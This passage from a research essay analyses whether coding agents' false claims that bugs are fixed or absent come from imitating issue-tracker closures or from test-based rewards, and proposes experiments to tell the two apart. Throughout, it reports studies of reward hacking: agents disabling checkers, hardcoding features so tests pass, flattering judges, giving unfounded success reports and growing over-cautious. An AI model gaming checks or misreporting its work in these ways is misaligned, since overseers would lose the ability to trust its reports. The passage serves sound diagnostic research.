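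The tests also differed in content from those developers usually keep in a project. An assertion states in advance what the program should do and makes the test fail if it does something else. The agents wrote three to six times as many commands that only displayed a value, so they had to decide afterwards whether the value was right. Such commands can help find a fault, but they are weaker evidence of a repair because a model that expects its repair to work may accept whatever appears.

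To see whether the tests mattered, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt, telling two models to write at least one test file and two others to write no new test files or scripts.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks in which test writing changed as intended | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 64.4% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37.0% | 371 | 366 |
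| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.4% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 75.2% | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. The amount of input and output changed much more. Without tests, Kimi K2 Thinking processed 49% less input and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner 33% less, while GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output when it had to write tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents' testing often resembles a habit more than a dependable check.

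The results are consistent with a modest benefit from writing tests. Together, the two models that stopped writing tests failed 113 tasks they had solved before and solved 91 they had failed. This is a net loss of 2.2 percentage points, but given chance variation, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about five points to a slight gain. The paper also identifies eight tasks where tests may have helped, mostly bugs with explicit steps or unusual conditions, but presents this finding as exploratory. The count of tests included only files with typical test names, so it would have missed any checks GPT-5.2 ran with direct commands or the project's own tests.

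Even if the tests made no difference, that wouldn't prove imitation. Reinforcement learning that scores the final patch doesn't penalize a harmless routine, so it could preserve the routine wherever it came from. Chen and colleagues raise mimicry as a possibility and say that they did not test the effects of training data. They also didn't examine what the agents claimed in their final reports. Tests that don't change the patch could still make those reports more accurate if a failing test led the agent to say that the bug remained.

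The difference between models is more direct evidence about imitation. All six developers probably trained on large amounts of public code, in which test files are common, yet one model almost never wrote them and another almost always did. Unless the training text differed greatly, something later in the process must have strongly influenced this behaviour. Adding a single instruction also changed the behaviour in more than a third of tasks for every model tested. If pretraining does leave habits in agents, they seem fairly easy to override, at least for something as visible as creating a file.

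### Objections and replies

Filtering weakens the argument about stale bots. The StarCoder filter removes comments from one such bot, "probot-stale", by name, and from any account with "[bot]" in its name, so most automatic warnings about inactivity would never reach the model. But the filter doesn't remove "cannot reproduce" comments written by people, and deleting bot comments may hide why an issue was closed. In the example where a bot closes the confirmed calendar bug, the maintainer's "Confirmed, thanks" would become the last words in the thread. Lozhkov and colleagues add the closing marker to any issue that is closed. If that includes issues closed by bots, the training text would contain a confirmed bug followed at once by closure, with no repair or explanation.

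Filters based on account names also miss agents that post through a person's account, as apparently happened on Fedora's tracker. If developers train new models on such threads, those models will learn partly from the verdicts of older agents. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this text is already used for training.

Another objection is that threads contain careful work as well as hasty verdicts. People post scripts, compare versions and correct each other, sometimes over dozens of comments. A model that imitates trackers should learn these habits too, and coding agents do often write scripts to reproduce a bug. Defenders of the argument could reply that short verdicts are more common, or that an agent's brief final message resembles a closing comment more than a long investigation. Both replies are plausible but need quantitative evidence. Without it, defenders could explain either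 careful or careless behavior by citing threads that resemble it, and no observation could count against the argument.

FixedBench found that agents often edit code that already works. This is the most serious difficulty for the imitation explanation, because a model that copied "works for me" closures should leave the code alone. The agents also accepted faulty patches, which fits imitation better, but the presence of a visible patch is a simpler explanation.

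One reply is that trackers and repositories also contain a lot of text in which one person reports a bug and another changes the code. The StarCoder2 data had nearly twice as many tokens from pull requests as from issues, and it included only pull requests that had been approved or merged. Every commit in the *Seed-Coder* data contains a change by definition. A session with editing tools also looks more like a contributor preparing a patch than a triager sorting reports. An agent that imitates contributors would edit first and then describe the edit as a fix, much as a commit message does.

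This reply is a defence of imitation in general, but not of the claim that agents imitate closures. If it is right, agents that make needless edits or claim unverified fixes are probably imitating merged changes rather than "works for me" comments. Cannot-reproduce closures could then explain only false claims that a bug is absent. Outcome rewards from tasks that always require a change would lead to the same behaviour, so the edits alone can't show whether imitation or reward is responsible.

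## What training rewards when an agent says it is finished

Coding agents that edit working code may be imitating contributors, or they may have learned to edit because only edits scored points in training. The usual reward for bug repair depends on whether tests pass, not on what the agent writes about its work. If every training task contains a real bug, an agent is never rewarded for leaving the code alone. In small experiments, models trained on rewards with similar features learned to give the same verdict on nearly all code, whether or not it was correct. It is less clear how much these experiments explain about the agents people use.

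### How a bug report becomes a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a pipeline that turns GitHub pull requests into training tasks. The pipeline takes a merged pull request linked to an issue and separates the repair from the new tests. It then restores the code from before the repair and builds a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. During training, the agent receives the issue and the old code, and its reward is 1 if the script passes on its final code and 0 if not.

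SWE-bench Verified selects its tasks in nearly the same way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) names four collections of such tasks for reinforcement learning (SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench) and notes that their hidden tests serve as the reward labels.

Under this kind of selection, a report becomes a task only if somebody merged a fix that came with a test. Reports that maintainers closed as WORKSFORME or won't-fix, or that a bot closed as stale, normally have no such fix. The Berlin report would never become a task if nobody acted on it after the triager's "works for me". If somebody later fixed the export and added a test, the report could become a task, but the agent would receive the code with the bug still in it.

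Later filters remove more of the doubtful cases. The Qwen team uses a model to flag tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match them, and many training recipes drop tasks that the model never solves. These filters are a sensible way to avoid misleading rewards, but they also remove reports that a careful triager would answer with a question, so the agent gets little practice at ending a task by asking one.

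A model can therefore learn opposite lessons from the same issue tracker at different stages of training. The pretraining text may include the tracker's cannot-reproduce closures, while the reinforcement learning tasks built from it come only from reports that ended in a fix.

### When editing pays

Suppose every task contains a live bug and an agent's edit repairs it with probability s. Editing then earns an average reward of s. Abstaining earns 0, the same as a failed edit, so the agent loses nothing by trying. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and make the above-average ones more likely, but under this reward an abstention can never be above average.

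Suppose training also includes tasks whose bug is already gone, with 1 point for leaving the code alone and 0 for any edit. Let q be the probability that the bug is still present, given what the agent has seen. Editing scores qs on average and abstaining scores 1 − q, so editing has the higher average score when qs > 1 − q, or q > 1/(1 + s).

| Chance that an edit repairs a live bug (s) | Editing pays if the bug is live with probability above |
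|---|---|
| 30% | 77% |
| 60% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 53% |

When training includes such tasks, trying to reproduce the bug becomes valuable because the result can change what the agent should do. Suppose a report has an 80% chance of describing a live bug, and each attempt to reproduce a live bug succeeds half the time. If s is 60%, the agent should still edit after one failed attempt, which lowers the probability to 67%, but should leave the code alone after a second, independent failure, which lowers it to 50%. If every training task has a live bug, failing to reproduce it is never a reason to stop, and reproduction helps the score only if it leads to a better repair.

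Adding tasks whose bug is already fixed would achieve little if the tests alone decided the score, because working code usually still passes after a harmless edit. Suppose 95% of needless edits leave the tests passing. If q is the probability that the bug is live and s is the probability that an edit fixes a live bug, editing scores qs + 0.95(1 − q) on average, and abstaining scores 1 − q. With s at 60%, editing scores higher whenever q is above about 8%. To discourage needless edits, the reward would have to count them as failures, as FixedBench does.

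Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that action bias comes from training on tasks that require a change. This arithmetic makes their conjecture plausible but doesn't test it. They recommend rewarding verification as well as patches. In their data, 69% of the runs that correctly left the program alone added a test for the issue, compared with 41% of those that made a needless edit. They suggest that the agents channelled their bias towards action into checking, but more careful runs may also simply have been more likely to do both.

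Measures against cheating could have a side effect here. When a score depends only on the final code, an agent can earn it by finding the original repair online. In the Qwen team's tests on three versions of SWE-bench, an average of 29% of runs by a model trained without monitoring both passed and used a suspicious shortcut, even though the team had already removed later commits from each project's history. The team then added a monitor that penalised behaviour such as searching for the original pull request, looking up commits, or using project records that might reveal the repair. That 29% fell to 0.6%, and the share of runs that passed without a shortcut rose from 40% to 61%.

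That is a large improvement in honest problem-solving. But in such training the project's history never contains the fix, and the agent can lose points for looking for one. In FixedBench, agents that looked at the history were much more likely to recognise that nothing needed changing. Training against shortcuts may therefore discourage agents from checking the history, which is the quickest way to discover that a colleague has already fixed the bug. This is a guess, but running FixedBench on models trained with and without the monitor could test it.

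### What a test score teaches about reports

Suppose an agent has finished its patch and is about to write its report. The tests give the same score whether it writes "fixed" or "I could not confirm the fix". Training on a successful run makes everything in it more likely, including the closing message, but either message would receive the same boost after a patch that passes and the same penalty after one that fails. These effects cancel out on average, so training on the score favours neither message.

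A reporting habit that a model learned by imitation in an earlier stage can therefore survive this kind of training. If a model learned from issue threads or fine-tuning examples to announce success without evidence, rewarding it for passing tests would not correct the habit. The habit could still change, because training that changes a model's behavior in one situation often changes its behavior in similar ones.

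The score discourages stopping early when more work would have produced a passing patch, but it gives no credit for a check that leaves the patch unchanged. If the agent has repaired the calendar export correctly, running the Berlin script again does not raise the score, even though that run is the agent's best evidence that the bug is fixed. A reward for correct verdicts would have a similar gap, because it would have given full marks to the responses in Gao's experiment that reached the right verdict but misstated a fact or claimed too much.

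Better tests make the reward more accurate without necessarily changing what the agent learns. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes an experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model trained on three sets of 512 tasks of similar difficulty. One set contained original tasks, another contained audited tasks, and the third contained audited tasks with extra tests. The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that the old tests had accepted, and lowered the average training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. But the model trained without the extra tests scored lower by about as much when its patches were graded with them, and success on new tasks did not change detectably. The extra tests mostly changed how patches were graded, though an experiment with a single small model could have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

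Training can also reward the checking itself. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) address the problem that tests agents write for their own patches accept many incorrect patches. They use reinforcement learning on known good repairs and faulty variants, and reward the assertions that detect the faulty ones. This encourages the agent to write tests that could show its own patch is wrong. The success rate on new issues rose from 31.9% to 35.2% in an earlier fine-tuning stage, so that gain is not evidence that rewarding checks works.

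### When a judge reads the text

Some rewards do depend on what the model writes. Developers use language models to judge work that tests can't score, such as the appearance of a web page. If the judge treats confident claims as true, training on its scores can encourage such claims.

Judge models often give too much weight to confident claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judge models on customer-service tasks in which a database showed whether the agent had succeeded. When an agent used phrases of confident completion, the judges' ratings rose by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the outcome. At best, a judge ranked a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving a judge the full task specification did not raise this above 65%. A simple word-frequency classifier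 trained on known outcomes reached 83% on new tasks.

Advani tested the judges as monitors and did not train any agents on their scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), another paper from the Qwen team, describes what happened when a judge's scores were used as a reward. The model in that project simulates the environments that agents work in and is not itself a coding agent. When an agent runs a command, for example, the model predicts the output. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency.

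During training, the simulator learned to add praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", to the output it was supposed to predict. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

In response, the Qwen team based a tenth of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence. It also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, and it gave the judge only the predicted output, without the simulator's reasoning. The case shows that a reward can teach a model to write false assurances, but the simulator's text was supposed to be a computer's output, so the case doesn't show that agents learned to write false work reports this way. An agent that practised in a simulator without these fixes might also receive false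 confirmations that its commands had worked.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar case outside coding. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON began adding claims that its answers were helpful or perfect, and its developers then introduced a rule against judging its own performance. But Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive reply that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Such replies fail with some judges, so the danger depends on which judge supplies the reward and whether it can check the work.

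Human users can check the work, but their reactions only partly show whether a report was true. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model label each user reply. Apart from the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team treats accepting a result and moving on to a new request as implicit approval, and prefers the neutral label when in doubt.

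Under these rules, a false claim counts against the agent if the user catches it, but would probably count as neutral or positive if the user believes it. The team reports improvements on five internal coding benchmarks after training on this feedback, so the feedback contains useful information. But without a separate check of the work, training could reduce only the false reports that users notice, or even favour claims that are harder to check.

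### Rewarding a claim that nobody can check

The most relevant training experiment concerns a claim much like "this bug does not exist". In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave small models a Python function and a description of what it should do. Half the functions contained a bug. The model could answer CORRECT, or it could answer BUGGY and supply an input on which the function fails. A program could confirm such a failure, but no number of tests can fully confirm that a function is correct.

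Every CORRECT answer earned b points without being checked, even when it falsely claimed that there was no bug. A BUGGY answer earned r points if its example was valid and nothing if it was invalid. Before this training, one of the models, a Qwen coder model with three billion parameters, found a valid example in 73.5% of its attempts. At that rate, if CORRECT earned 1 point, a valid example would have to earn more than about 1.36 points for an honest attempt to score higher on average.

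In general, if p is the chance that an attempt produces a valid example, honesty pays when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen coder and Phi-3.5, another small model, at several values of this ratio:

| Ratio pr/b | Result on buggy functions | Correct functions called correct: Qwen coder | Correct functions called correct: Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 80% | 74% |
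| 0.95 | At most 3% still called buggy | – | – |
| 1.25 | Fell nearly to zero, then began to recover | – | – |
| 2 | Both models kept reporting most bugs | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% and 87% called buggy | 45% | 52% |

The simple payoff comparison predicted the collapse at 0.95, but it doesn't explain the early fall at 1.25 or the damage at 3. Both happened because training on one function also changes the model's answers on others. CORRECT is the right answer for half of the functions, and learning to give it there made the model give it more often on buggy ones. At the start, this effect was so strong that honesty rose immediately only when the ratio exceeded about 2.1. Above about 2.2, the opposite effect was stronger, and the model began to call correct functions buggy. With these models and this reward, almost no setting improved one verdict from the start without harming the other.

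The run closest to ordinary bug-repair training used only buggy functions. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder quickly learned to report bugs, reaching 92% after ten steps, compared with 26% when the training also included correct functions. But by step 30 it no longer called any correct function correct, down from 80% before. Training only on buggy functions had removed its ability, or at least its tendency, to call a function correct.

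This is the best support here for the idea that one-sided tasks create a one-sided habit, but it comes from a single run with a small model that judged short functions and edited nothing. The effect could be much weaker in a large agent, which learns from many kinds of task and can read the project's history.

Bottman and Oblomkov found that actually checking a model's evidence had a benefit beyond the points awarded. They used logic puzzles in which the model had to say whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. In some runs, a program checked the evidence for the honest answer. In others, the reward for that answer was random but had the same average at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with real checks first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four with random rewards collapsed. With real checks, the models got better at producing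 valid evidence, so honest answers gradually earned more reward.

Earlier training also affected honesty. A model that spent 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then 100 at 0.95 stayed between 89% and 99% honest after the change. Models trained at 0.95 throughout fell to between 6% and 48% honest before they recovered. Models with the same final reward can therefore behave differently, so it is risky to infer the cause of an agent's habit from the last stage of its training.

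Training can also make an agent too cautious. In a separate experiment with school mathematics, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. It answered about 70% of the problems correctly when it tried. With a penalty of about 3 points it kept answering, but with a penalty of about 9 it almost always said "I don't know". A developer who punished false fix claims this harshly might get an agent that never claims a fix, even when it has fixed the bug.

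A collapsed model may still have had the information it needed. Bottman and Oblomkov studied ten models that had stopped giving the honest answer on the logic puzzles. They applied a simple classifier, fitted before the training began, to the models' internal activity. It still ranked a true case above a false one in 92% to 99% of comparisons. If the same were true of coding agents, some false claims that a bug is absent would be failures to report the bug more than failures to detect it. The puzzle result can't establish this, because deciding whether a large program contains a bug is much harder than solving the puzzles.

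### How far reward explains current agents

Current agents sometimes treat passing tests as the whole job. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for another web framework. A set of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration page, and the agents could never read the tests themselves.

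In six runs the agents couldn't run the tests either. They built real libraries but stopped with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing. In another twelve runs the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed. Eleven ended with a score of 221 or 222, and in the other the agent never ran the tests. But in seven of the eleven, at least one feature worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration page, while the library's own version was unused or did not exist.

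One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file and had no library. Its closing message still listed standalone parts for the table, along with sorting, selection and resizing, and mentioned 222 passing tests. The instructions for every run called for reusable parts, and half of the runs with test access were also told that the tests were an aid and not the goal.

One would expect this behaviour from models rewarded in training for passing tests. But the tests were also the clearest feedback available during the work, so a model without such training might have relied on them too. Ma and colleagues varied access to the tests but not the training, so their results don't show whether training caused the behaviour.

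Reward explains needless edits more naturally than imitation of "works for me" closures does, but the simplest version of the reward explanation predicts too many needless edits. If agents were never rewarded for leaving code unchanged and fully applied that lesson to new tasks, they should almost always edit. Yet Sonnet 4.6, given only the bug report, left the code alone in about two thirds of the FixedBench tasks with nothing to repair. Other training, or the evidence the agent sees, must often outweigh any learned pressure to edit.

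Agents' behavior on partly fixed code is harder to explain. They left it alone at least as often as fully fixed code, although they had to edit it to pass the tests. They may have believed that the earlier patch worked and that an edit was unlikely to raise the score. But agents shown a complete fix had the same reason to stop, and the reward explanation has to account for those that edited anyway. A visible patch may weaken the habit of editing, whether or not the patch works. That would fit both results, but the patch, rather than the reward, would then explain why agents left the code alone.

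The difficulty of the bugs is another possible explanation. Without the faulty patch, Sonnet 4.6 repaired only 27% of the bugs in this group, compared with 72% in the main set. If the reward gave a point for correct abstention, editing would have the higher expected reward only when the bug was more than 79% likely to still be there, compared with 58% for the main set. An agent could then sensibly leave a hard bug alone even if it suspected the bug remained. But this explanation requires that training rewarded some abstentions, whereas the explanation of needless edits assumes that it rewarded few or none. Applying both explanations to the same agent would require knowing which tasks its developers included in training and how they scored them.

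## Experiments that could separate imitation from reward

Outsiders can't see the text and rewards used to train a commercial agent, but they can train open models and control both. Four kinds of experiment could help show whether false claims about bugs come from tracker text or from reward: comparing a model's checkpoints (versions saved during training), retraining with edited tracker text, fine-tuning on closure threads, and tracing a claim to the documents that most influenced it. Nobody appears to have run these experiments on claims about bugs, but researchers have run similar ones on other behaviour.

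All four need the same test set of reports, covering both live bugs and bugs already fixed. Imitating "works for me" closures should produce false claims that a bug is absent, especially in runs where the agent never tried to trigger the failure. Rewarding passing tests on live bugs should produce needless edits, and a judge that reads the closing message could also reward unverified claims of a fix.

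The instructions must also stay the same, because rewording them in FixedBench changed how often agents abstained by enough to hide an effect of training. The test must be large as well. If removing closure threads cut the share of live bugs wrongly reported as absent from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 435 live bugs per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, or fewer if both models were tested on the same bugs.

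### Comparing checkpoints

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model family with a published training pipeline. The models go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and then reinforcement learning. The developers also made RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained base model.

If agents imitate issue trackers, false claims that a bug is absent should appear before reinforcement learning begins. If reward is responsible, needless edits should be rare at first and increase during reinforcement learning, even in Olmo's RL-Zero, which has no fine-tuning examples to copy. Researchers would first have to check how many issue threads are in Olmo's training data, because a model that wasn't trained on any can't imitate them.

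The closest experiment is about sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models with seven or eight billion parameters. It used multiple-choice questions and read each answer's probability directly from the model. When the prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, every base model already leaned towards it. The base models also ranked sources much as the models later trained from them did, agreeing on the direction of 196 of 200 comparisons.

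Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the researchers replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, while the released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence ones. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning then reduced it. A habit that is missing from the base model may therefore come from fine-tuning examples rather than from reward.

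Yao and colleagues also show that a simple count can mislead. Later training made models hold their answers more firmly, so they changed their answers less often even when a claim influenced them just as much. Similarly, a checkpoint that is better at finding bugs will make fewer false claims that a bug is absent, even if it is just as ready to dismiss the bugs it can't find.

A base model also can't work as an agent without some tuning, because it hasn't learned to use tools reliably. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), a study of small models that write scripts, tried reinforcement learning directly on a base model and concluded that the model needs some supervised fine-tuning first. Researchers could avoid both problems by showing every checkpoint the same recorded session, including the report, the commands and their output, and measuring how likely each checkpoint is to write "fixed", "cannot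 reproduce" or a question next. This would test what a model concludes from the recorded evidence, but not how it would investigate the issue itself.

The closest comparison for reinforcement learning on code is in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which trained two models on ordinary repair tasks from SWE-smith. One model's earlier character training was based on assigned rules, and the other's on rules grounded in values. Cheating on Impossible-SWEbench, where the tests conflict with the task, fell below its starting rate in both models. On a similar benchmark of shorter problems, cheating stayed at 0.5% in one model and rose to 6.4% in the other. Lying on a separate honesty benchmark rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. Ordinary coding rewards can reduce one kind of misconduct while another increases. None of these benchmarks requires a model to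 determine whether a bug exists, so the results don't predict how this training would affect false claims that a bug is absent.

The choice of checkpoint also matters. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 items about instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like power because they help with almost any goal. The rate of this behaviour was 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 38% after preference tuning and 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. It had fallen to about 12% by the final checkpoint, so results that ended at step 200 would have suggested that reinforcement learning increased the behaviour.

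Even a complete series of checkpoints can't isolate a cause, because each stage changes the data, the format and the training method together. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes this limit of its own comparison of public checkpoints. A jump during reinforcement learning would point to that stage, but researchers would still have to change the reward and repeat the training to show that the reward caused it.

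### Editing the threads and retraining

To test the effect of tracker text directly, researchers could train two models on data that differs only in the closure threads. Editing the threads would be better than deleting them, which would also remove bug reports and technical discussion. In the Berlin thread, "works for me" could become "the row appears on Windows with the clock set to UTC; which time zone are you in?" Both models would then go through the same reinforcement learning. If agents imitate closures, the model trained on the edited threads should still make fewer false absence claims. If reward determines the behaviour, the two models should differ little.

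In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with text about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion of selected material, then asked each model to choose between a harmful and an acceptable action in thousands of scenarios. The figures below are for the scenarios that had matching synthetic documents.

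| Training text | Harmful choices by the base model |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added documents in which AI behaves badly | 51% |
| About 1% added documents in which AI behaves well | 9% |

Part of the effect survived supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the unfiltered one, so more text showing a bad habit doesn't reliably lead to more of that habit in the finished model.

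These results make it plausible that closure threads affect later behaviour, but the effect could be much smaller. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, but if one in a hundred issue conversations in StarCoder's data ended in a failure to reproduce, those threads would make up only about 0.07% of its training mix. Tice and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning or agents, which are central to this question. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so a pair of models would take about 40,000.

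An experiment that edits only the last part of pretraining needs less compute. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) ran one on Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter model in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. In the model's late training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay", and making the model start its answer that way raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and retrained the model. When made to start with "Chicken", the retrained model answered 37.2% correctly, compared with 2.4% without the edit.

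However, the old cue still worked. Answers that the researchers started with "Okay" were right 38.3% of the time, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. But the probability that the model would choose the word itself at that point fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Removing closure threads late in training might likewise make "works for me" rare without erasing the habit. Researchers should therefore test the edited model with both ordinary bug reports and prompts laid out like tracker threads.

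The tools for a full experiment exist. *Rewriting History* (2025) gives a recipe for editing OLMo 2's pretraining documents and restarting from a saved checkpoint, though its larger model restarts after only 2,000 or 3,000 steps, which is probably too early for the model to be able to repair software. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a treated OLMo 2 model and a control through late pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and two rounds of reinforcement learning, using the same post-training data for both. The paper studied how to detect that a text was in the training data, but the same procedure would suit closure threads.

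### Fine-tuning on closure threads

A cheaper experiment would further train three copies of an existing model. The first would train on bug reports that end in "cannot reproduce", the second on the same reports followed by a careful investigation, and the third on unrelated text. All three would then go through reinforcement learning on bug repair. If imitation is the cause, the first copy should falsely claim more often that a bug is absent, and this difference should persist after reinforcement learning. If reward is the cause, reinforcement learning on bugs that are present should remove the difference, because an agent that denies the bug and changes nothing scores zero.

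A rise in false absence claims right after fine-tuning on closure threads would not be surprising, since almost any model will imitate a behaviour after seeing enough examples. The result would be informative only if a realistic number of threads changed how agents behave after later training. Even then, it would show only that closure threads can cause the behaviour, and today's agents could have acquired it another way.

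*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a small share of cheating examples in the training data can matter. The researchers gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing either file. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, involved cheating but had stayed in the data because they passed the check.

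After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then quickly made some of them cheat more, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated in over 96% of cases. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B remained near zero.

The form of cheating also depended on how a model had learned it. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the checking program, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reward alone, instead changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. A similar comparison could help with bug reports. False claims that a bug is absent would point more to imitation if they repeated maintainers' usual reasons, such as "probably fixed in another bug", than if they simply ended the task.

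Training a model on text that describes a behaviour may affect it less than training it on examples of that behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who choose ships according to a charter. They then fine-tuned the models on cases where the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens of these documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model could still explain and endorse the charter.

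In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Issue threads are also documents rather than records of agents at work, so even modest agent training could override their effect. Similarly, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on rewards as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misconduct that can follow from learning to cheat.

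The instruction examples in such an experiment must not reintroduce the habit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about cheating, then on instructions with telltale terms filtered out, and finally on coding with rewards. For closure threads, the filter would have to catch both "cannot reproduce" and unsupported claims of success.

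It would also have to account for examples written by other models. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that an agent trained on successful runs by o3-mini stopped using tools, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its actions in separate turns. Joining those turns fixed the problem. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that an agent trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs adopted all of Claude's types of action. An agent could therefore pick up a habit by imitating a teacher model that had learned it from reward, rather than by imitating an issue tracker.

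The starting model may also have already gone through reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two older models because newer ones usually had, which could mask or alter the effect under study.

### Tracing a claim to its training documents

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a training example had counted for more or less. Researchers could use them to rank training documents by their influence on a false absence claim. If the model is imitating closure threads, those threads should rank near the top, and removing them and retraining should reduce such claims. The retraining is essential, since a thread might rank highly only because it discusses the same software.

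Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, carried out both steps for another behaviour. OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests, but after preference tuning it complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. They compared the model's internal activity during this behaviour with its activity on each of the 378,341 pairs of responses used in preference tuning, then removed the 30,000 pairs that matched best and repeated the tuning. This cut the harmful responses by 63%. Reversing the preferred response in those pairs instead cut them by 78%.

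Excluding retraining, ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on influence-style calculations. The cheaper method needs pairs of better and worse responses. It could test whether preference tuning had rewarded confident closing messages, but it couldn't be applied to issue threads in pretraining, which have no rejected alternatives.

Influence functions work on single documents, but they are approximate and require a lot of computation. *Concept Influence* (2026) found them worse than methods based on internal activity at identifying the fine-tuning data behind sycophancy. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used them to study fine-tuning examples in mathematics and code, and kept the calculation manageable by ignoring changes in one of the model's main components. Tracing a claim through billions of pretraining documents would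 be even harder.

A negative result would also be hard to interpret. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so there may be no document that explains the behavior. If no closure thread ranked highly, the cause of premature completion could be reward, the fine-tuning examples, or thousands of threads that each had a tiny effect.

### When reward amplifies an imitated habit

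Imitation and reward can also work together. A model may learn a habit from text but rarely show it, then do so much more often once training rewards it. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, some models needed examples before they cheated. These models did not learn to cheat from reward alone and hardly cheated after fine-tuning alone, so it can be pointless to ask which cause was the real one.

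*OPD Before RL* (2026) provides the closest parallel to an unfounded "fixed", and it found that the same reward had very different effects depending on what a model had learned before. A judge scored answers to science questions against a list of requirements. One model first learned from answers that a teacher had written to satisfy such lists. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly claimed to meet the requirements without supplying the content. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a model that had instead practised on its own answers with a teacher's guidance. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's barely changed.

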